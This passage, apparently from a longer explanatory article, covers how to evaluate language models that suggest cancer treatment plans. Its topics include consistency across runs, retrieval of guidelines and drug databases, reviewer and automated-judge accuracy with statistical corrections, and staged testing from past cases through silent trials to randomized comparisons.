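The best setups matched the doctors' final treatment for 36.4% of patients, and the worst for 11.2%. This was a strict test because the model had to reach exactly the same point in the decision tree. Two doctors who separately traced the same 11 records agreed on the final treatment for only about 64% of them.

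Unell and colleagues also built a *verifier*, a simple statistical model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Its most useful inputs were how often a model repeated its own answer and how many other models chose the same path. They trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

The verifier had an average AUROC of 0.804. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

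$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score, and ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

A verifier with an AUROC of 0.804 is useful but far from sufficient to make a model safe. It might accept 75% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right for 36 patients out of 100, the verifier would then accept 27 correct answers and about 19 wrong ones, so roughly four in ten accepted answers would be wrong. With a more accurate model, fewer wrong answers would get through. The verifier predicts only whether an answer matches the guideline path, not whether a wrong answer would hurt the patient.

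The results varied between models, from 0.703 to 0.981. Llama 3.3 had the highest value but was the least accurate model. Unell and colleagues point out that its many wrong answers made the verifier's task easier. The correlation between consistency and correct treatment was 0.935 for GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort. It was only 0.129 for DeepSeek-R1, so that model's consistency was a poor guide to whether it was right. A hospital would have to check the warning signal separately for each model it used.

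Disagreement between runs also helped locate errors. About 40% of the models' errors occurred at the five points in the decision tree where their own runs disagreed most. Many of these involved the stage of the cancer or whether earlier care had followed the guideline. Reviewing only those five points would still miss most errors.

A model can give the same wrong answer in every run if the runs share a source of error, such as a wrong stage in the patient's file or a general tendency to overtreat. The OncoDaily post describes a 59-year-old woman who had already had a mastectomy for a 2-millimeter breast cancer that had not reached her lymph nodes. ChatGPT apparently recommended or considered chemotherapy in every run, but none of the experts recommended it.

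A model that always gives the same answer can also make a difficult decision look easy. *The imitation game* tested four models on the five sarcoma cases from the study of 21 specialist boards, running each case 21 times per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer every time for all five. In the median case, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 each gave their most common answer in only 47.6% of runs. Claude's consistency did not reflect consensus among specialists, since only a third of the boards gave the most common answer in their median case.

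Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, but that answer may be dangerous. In the Ankara colorectal study, MedGemma still produced 37 harmful plans for 300 patients at temperature 0.

### New drugs and new guidelines

Outdated knowledge may cause the same error in every run. A model can't learn about a drug from training data collected before the drug was approved. Retrieval can supply the missing information if someone keeps the library up to date.

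Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston tested this with the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a database that links genetic changes in tumors to approved drugs. Experts update it monthly or quarterly. An early version of the study, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, used 234 pairings of drugs and biomarkers:

| Setup | Accuracy |
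|---|---|
| Model alone | 54–69% |
| With retrieval from unstructured text | 73–85% |
| With retrieval from a structured database | 91–99% |

The library's format evidently mattered as well as its content. But even with the structured database, precision was 79.9%, so about one in five of the treatments the system listed was not in the answer key.

Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) published the final version as *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*. Dougherty reports in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant* that GPT-4o alone was 85.9% to 89.3% accurate, depending on the prompt. This is much higher than the early version's figures for the model alone, so how much retrieval helps seems to depend heavily on the test. With retrieval, the system was 93% accurate on about 100 questions from practicing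 oncologists.

The system still made a dangerous kind of error, sometimes inventing an approved drug for a patient when none existed. After the researchers made its answers less random, it reported that it had found no approved option. They intend the tool only for research. Finding an approved drug is a much narrower task than planning treatment, because an approved drug may still be wrong for a patient with poor kidney function or a tumor that a surgeon could remove.

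Retrieval has also helped with broader treatment questions. Dukes, Yost and colleagues compared three systems on 50 gynecologic cancer cases in *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation* (2026). Three gynecologic oncologists scored each answer from −1 to +1 for following guidelines and avoiding made-up information. GPT-5 averaged 0.65 alone and 0.83 with retrieval from the NCCN guidelines. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that drew on published research but didn't yet have access to those guidelines, averaged 0.70.

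The improvement from 0.65 to 0.83 is unlikely to be due to chance, but guideline retrieval did not eliminate errors. The graders also agreed poorly about made-up information, so the scores are less reliable for that kind of error. Dukes and colleagues caution that the results don't show clinical safety or better patient outcomes.

*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* notes that guidelines may also lag behind new evidence, and gives the example of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer for which several new kinds of treatment have become available. A model that follows a retrieved guideline exactly can therefore omit a better treatment. Having the model search recent research as well could help, but it might lead the model to recommend a promising drug before good evidence supports it.

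### How long a result stays valid

Dukes and colleagues tested OpenEvidence in October and November 2025, and it scored 0.70. OpenEvidence gained access to the NCCN guidelines on April 27, 2026, almost three months before the study was published. The score was already outdated at publication because doctors could no longer use the version tested.

Most published tumor board studies tested models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may be safer and more consistent, so an older model's failure rate isn't evidence that a current model fails as often. Good results from an older model also aren't enough to approve a new one.

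Comparing separate studies is a poor way to measure progress. Asoglu and colleagues note that an earlier study of GPT-4o found kappas of 0.211 to 0.376, similar to what they found for ChatGPT-5, and infer that a newer model doesn't by itself close the gap with experts. But the earlier study included 102 patients with various cancers and used different graders. Harder cases or stricter grading in the later study could have hidden a real improvement.

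A better method is to test the old and new versions on the same set of cases, with the same prompt and settings. Suppose the old version makes critical errors for six of 300 patients and the new one for three. The new version looks safer, although the difference could be due to chance. But if two of its three errors affect patients for whom the old version gave safe advice, the update has also introduced new dangers that the totals alone would not show.

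Each version also needs to be run several times per case. In Adana, at least 42% of pairs of answers from the same model differed, so comparing one old answer with one new answer would show many changes even if the model had stayed the same. Five runs of 300 cases would produce 1,500 plans, which would cost under $15 at the Split study's price of less than one US cent per answer. The main expense would be the specialists' time, some of which they could save by grouping plans that match, including in doses and precautions, and reviewing each group at once.

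The cases should stay the same, but when a new trial changes the best treatment, specialists need to revise the reference answers and grade both versions again. The hospital should also keep the cases private so that developers can't train a model on them, and add recent patients to reflect new drugs and tests. It should repeat the test whenever the retrieval library changes, because a new guideline passage can alter a patient's plan even when the model stays the same.

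## Weighing reviewer judgment against outcome data

Specialists can review a new version of a model within weeks. If its plan for Ruth includes full-dose cisplatin, they can reject it before she receives the drug. Outcome data reveal a danger only after it has hurt someone. By the time researchers know which patients relapsed, the developer will usually have replaced the model.

Reviewers are much less useful when their whole profession is wrong, as surgeons were about radical mastectomy. Outcome data can correct such a mistake, which makes them the better source on whether a treatment rule is right. But they are weak evidence about any single plan, so reviewers are better at judging whether a plan breaks a known rule.

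### How accurate the reviewers are

Like a laboratory test, a reviewer can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous plans that the reviewer flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe plans that the reviewer passes. Suppose 2% of a model's plans contain a critical error, and the reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. For 1,000 plans, the expected results are:

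| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No critical error | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All plans | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The reviewers flag 6.5% of the plans, more than three times the true error rate. Only about a quarter of their flags are right because there are 49 times as many safe plans as dangerous ones.

If we know how accurate the reviewers are, we can work backward from their flags to the true rate. The share of plans they flag, $f$, depends on the true error rate $\theta$, the sensitivity $Se$ and the specificity $Sp$:

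$$f = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.065 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.015}{0.75} = 0.02$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for automated graders and estimating their sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labeled.

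When errors are rare, a small change in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected error rate. If the true specificity were 93.5% instead of 95%, reviewers would raise 65 false alarms in 1,000 plans even if every plan were safe, so the corrected error rate would be zero. If it were 97%, the corrected rate would be 4.5%. Researchers would need about 1,800 safe plans to measure a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when reviewers do little better than guessing, because the denominator in the correction is then small.

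A second group of specialists can avoid most of this problem by checking the 65 flags. If they correctly confirm 16 errors, dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of 20 errors in 1,000 plans, which no longer depends on the first group's specificity. The estimate is still imprecise because 16 is a small number, and chance alone would make any rate from about 1.1% to 3.2% plausible.

### Planted errors and repeated ratings

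Researchers can test reviewers by planting known errors in some plans. The share of those errors that reviewers catch measures their sensitivity, and the share of safe, unaltered plans that they pass measures their specificity. The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would inflate the reviewers' measured sensitivity.

Reviewers may also be more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, an automated judge correctly recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these figures to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, but the test set had no pairs of that kind. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the judge was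 equally accurate on them. A cancer study would take the same risk if it measured its reviewers' accuracy on breast cancer plans and used the figures to correct its results for lung cancer plans.

Repeated ratings also provide an estimate of reviewer sensitivity, without planted errors. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 1,250 plans. Each finds 20 errors that other specialists confirm, and 16 of these are the same. The second reviewer caught 16 of the 20 errors the first one found, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. The 20 errors the second reviewer found are then probably about 80% of the total, which would be 25. Together the reviewers found 24, so they missed about one.

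This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as automated graders do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks and guidelines presumably miss some of the same errors too, and neither method will reveal a mistaken belief that all of them hold.

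Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, two independent clinicians judged the same 50 answers. The first considered 52% appropriate, and the second 70%. GPT-5.5 approved 84%, so it was too lenient by 32 percentage points if the first clinician is right and by 14 if the second is. Planting clear errors avoids this problem because the researchers know where the errors are.

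### Calibrating an automated jury

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that automated judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Agreement depends heavily on the standard used. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* reports that 13 of 49 studies involved no human experts.

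*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers can adjust an automated jury to match an expert panel. The study compared ten models with ward doctors on 300 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists decided on the correct diagnoses, and three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the models' and doctors' answers against those diagnoses. The study tested diagnosis, mostly outside oncology, but the same method could be used for treatment plans.

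*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers calibrated the jury's scores. The specialists scored 330 of the answers from 1 to 5, and the jury's scores for the same answers were about a point lower on average. The researchers corrected this with *isotonic regression*, which converts each juror's score into the average score that the specialists gave to similar answers. If the specialists typically gave a 4 where a juror gave a 3, the juror's 3 becomes a 4. The conversion never reverses the order in which a juror ranked two answers. To check the method, the researchers repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest.

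This calibration is useful for comparing averages but poorly suited to counting dangerous answers. Before calibration, 10% to 18% of each model's answers had low safety scores. Afterward, 2% or fewer did, though the answers were the same. The share fell partly because calibration raised the scores by about a point, while Bassett and colleagues raised the cutoff only from 2 to 2.5. Isotonic regression also predicts an average, which pulls extreme scores, including those of the most dangerous answers, toward the middle.

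Rouillard and colleagues separately examined dangerous answers, those the specialists had given a safety score of 1 or 2. The jury scored these at least three points higher than the specialists had in 4.2% of cases, and a second human panel did so in 16.7%. The jury's lower rate could easily be due to chance, because the second panel scored only 30 answers in all. The percentages are consistent with four misses out of 95 for the jury and two out of 12 for the panel. The jurors also shared mistakes, with a majority overrating five of the eight answers that at least one juror overrated by this much.

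The specialists also made mistakes. They marked one answer as unsafe for leaving out tuberculosis, although the answer had included it. Two senior panels later reviewed the 20 cases where the models and the specialists disagreed most. When the jury used the senior panels' diagnoses as the standard, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists. These were unusual cases, and the senior doctors could see both sets of diagnoses, but the result suggests that the specialists were wrong in some cases where the models had appeared to be.

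Estimates of critical errors are better when they start from the specialists' count. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a method that does this. Suppose specialists find critical errors in 2% of 500 plans, while an automated jury flags 6% of the same plans and 7% of 5,000 others. PPI++ raises the 2% estimate by a fraction of that one-point difference, and the fraction is larger when the jury's flags correlate more strongly with the specialists' judgments. If the jury is poor, the estimate stays close to the specialists' count.

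### When reviewers and outcomes conflict

Suppose reviewers approve a model's plans, but patients whose treatment matched those plans die sooner than other patients. Researchers should first test whether the matched patients were sicker to begin with, as they were in the Korean liver cancer registry. They can compare the two groups on something the plans couldn't have affected, such as emergency admissions in the year before diagnosis. If the matched patients were already doing worse, the reviewers' judgment should stand for the time being.

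If a bad result comes from a well-run randomized trial, differences between the patients are an unlikely explanation, and the outcomes should outweigh the reviewers' judgment even if no reviewer can find a fault in the plans. But a hospital shouldn't wait for a trial when the harm has an obvious possible cause. Several cases of kidney failure after the model recommended cisplatin would justify suspending those recommendations while specialists reread the files.

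The opposite conflict arises when reviewers object to the plans but patients do better. Researchers should first ask whether the study could have detected the harm the reviewers fear. A six-month study, for example, could miss most of the relapses caused by leaving out surgery.

The reviewers may also be right about a few patients while the model helps the rest. Suppose its advice prevents 30 relapses among 1,000 patients but includes a fatal dose for two others. The hospital should block those two doses even though the average outcome improves. But if the reviewers object only because a treatment is unfamiliar, and it has better outcomes in a randomized trial with long enough follow-up, they should accept it. Without such a trial, their objection should prevail whenever the possible harm is irreversible.

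When a small study produces favorable reviews and good patient outcomes, researchers should calculate what error rate it could have missed. If reviewers who catch every critical error find none in 50 plans, the true rate could still be about 6%. If reviewers catch only 80% of critical errors, it could be about 7%. Good outcomes in the same 50 patients add little reassurance, since a rare fatal error might not have occurred among them. Neither source can establish that the system is safe, so the hospital should study more patients before relaxing its supervision.

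### Whether a good outcome excuses a contraindicated drug

Suppose the board overlooks the problem, Ruth gets the full dose of cisplatin, and her kidneys recover. It isn't obvious whether the model's plan should still count as a critical error.

A dangerous plan that happens to cause no harm was still dangerous when the model wrote it, which is one reason to count it as an error. If half of the patients who received a contraindicated drug escaped harm, excusing those cases would halve the reported error rate, even though the next patient would face the same risk. People also tend to judge a decision by its result, so reviewers should grade plans before they learn what happened to the patients. This keeps them from marking down a good plan because the patient died.

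Some contraindications are wrong. Doctors long avoided giving beta blockers to patients with heart failure, until randomized trials showed that some of these drugs reduced deaths. A model that had recommended those drugs before the trials would have failed a safety gate based on contraindications, even though its advice later proved right. Some contraindications are also a matter of degree, and a tumor board may accept a risk of kidney damage when the alternative is leaving a curable cancer untreated.

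These are good reasons to revise a rule when trials contradict it and to allow reasoned exceptions, but they don't justify excusing a plan because one patient was lucky. Reviewers could accept a plan that discussed Ruth's kidney disease, explained why the benefit was worth the risk, and adjusted the dose and monitoring. A plan for full-dose cisplatin that never mentions her kidneys should count as a critical error even if she does well.

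### Testing in stages

Early tests have to rely mostly on reviewers, because nobody should follow a model's advice just to find out whether it is harmful. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) present the DECIDE-AI guideline in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It covers the first small studies in which an AI tool affects real patients' care. They compare this stage to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which look closely at safety before a large phase 3 trial tests whether a drug works. The guideline has 27 items on what researchers should report, including safety and how people use the tool, but it doesn't prescribe a study design. The related SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines cover the protocols and reports of larger trials.

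*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out stages for evaluating AI that helps choose heart drugs: tests on past cases, tests on patients from other places and times, a silent trial in which clinicians don't see the AI's output, early clinical use, a randomized trial, and monitoring afterward. A similar sequence would suit cancer treatment. The stopping rules in this table are illustrative, and a hospital would need to set its own before each stage began.

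| Stage | What a good result can rule out | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Frequent critical errors | An error rate that could exceed the hospital's limit, or a repeated dangerous error that the developer can't fix |
| Silent running beside a live board | Frequent failures caused by current records | Missing or garbled files, or clearly more critical errors than on past cases |
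| Supervised use with incident reporting | Dangerous advice often getting past the board | Serious harm linked to the advice, or a third critical error in a final plan within the first 100 patients |
| Randomized comparison | A large increase in serious side effects or relapses | Clear evidence of harm when an independent committee checks the early results |

The past cases should include deliberately difficult files, such as one that gives two different cancer stages or lacks a kidney test result. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for researchers to document such stress tests before an AI tool is deployed.

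In silent running, as with HemaGuide in Heidelberg, the model writes a plan for each new patient but the board doesn't see it. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) show in *The silent trial* why good results on old records aren't enough. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing, because it classified every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was a change in the image file format. After the researchers fixed it, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. A treatment model could fail in a similar way if a hospital switched from typed to scanned pathology reports.

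Researchers can also check silent plans against facts that emerge soon afterward, an approach that *AI as an intervention* supports. If the model calls Ruth's tumor resectable and she has surgery, her surgeon will soon know whether it was. The study also needs a rule for what to do when a silent plan reveals a danger that the board has missed. For example, a doctor outside the board could read each plan promptly and warn the board if necessary. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found a lack of clear guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run them.

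Once the board can see the advice, the hospital should record each dangerous recommendation, whether the board caught it, and each good suggestion the board rejected. Incident reports alone will miss many errors, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, likewise argues that a near-zero error rate reported by an insensitive detector is almost no guide to the true rate. Independent specialists should therefore read a random sample of the plans that nobody has reported.

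The limit of three critical errors in 100 patients would stop the study about 8% of the time if the true rate of critical errors in final plans were 1%, and about 88% of the time if it were 5%. A stricter limit would catch a dangerous tool sooner but would also stop more studies of acceptable tools.

The last stage compares patients' outcomes with and without the advice. Randomizing whole hospitals makes sense because a board that sees the model's advice for some patients may start to treat the others differently. But patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 300 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial needs about four times as many patients as one that randomizes individuals.

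Advice also changes treatment for only some patients. A trial needs about 290 patients per group to detect a benefit as large as trastuzumab's in cancer-free survival. If the model's advice gave that benefit to a quarter of patients and changed nothing for the rest, the average difference would be a quarter as large, and the trial would need about 16 times as many patients. Randomizing by hospital would raise the number to about 18,500 per group, or more than 60 hospitals. A smaller trial could still detect a large increase in serious side effects, but reviewers would have to keep looking for rare fatal errors.

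If the model is updated during the program, the hospital should retest it on the past cases and run it silently for another period before the board sees its advice. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that older frameworks assume fixed inputs and outputs, whereas language models change quickly and depend on their prompts. Hospitals will have few examples to follow, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, update and retire their models.
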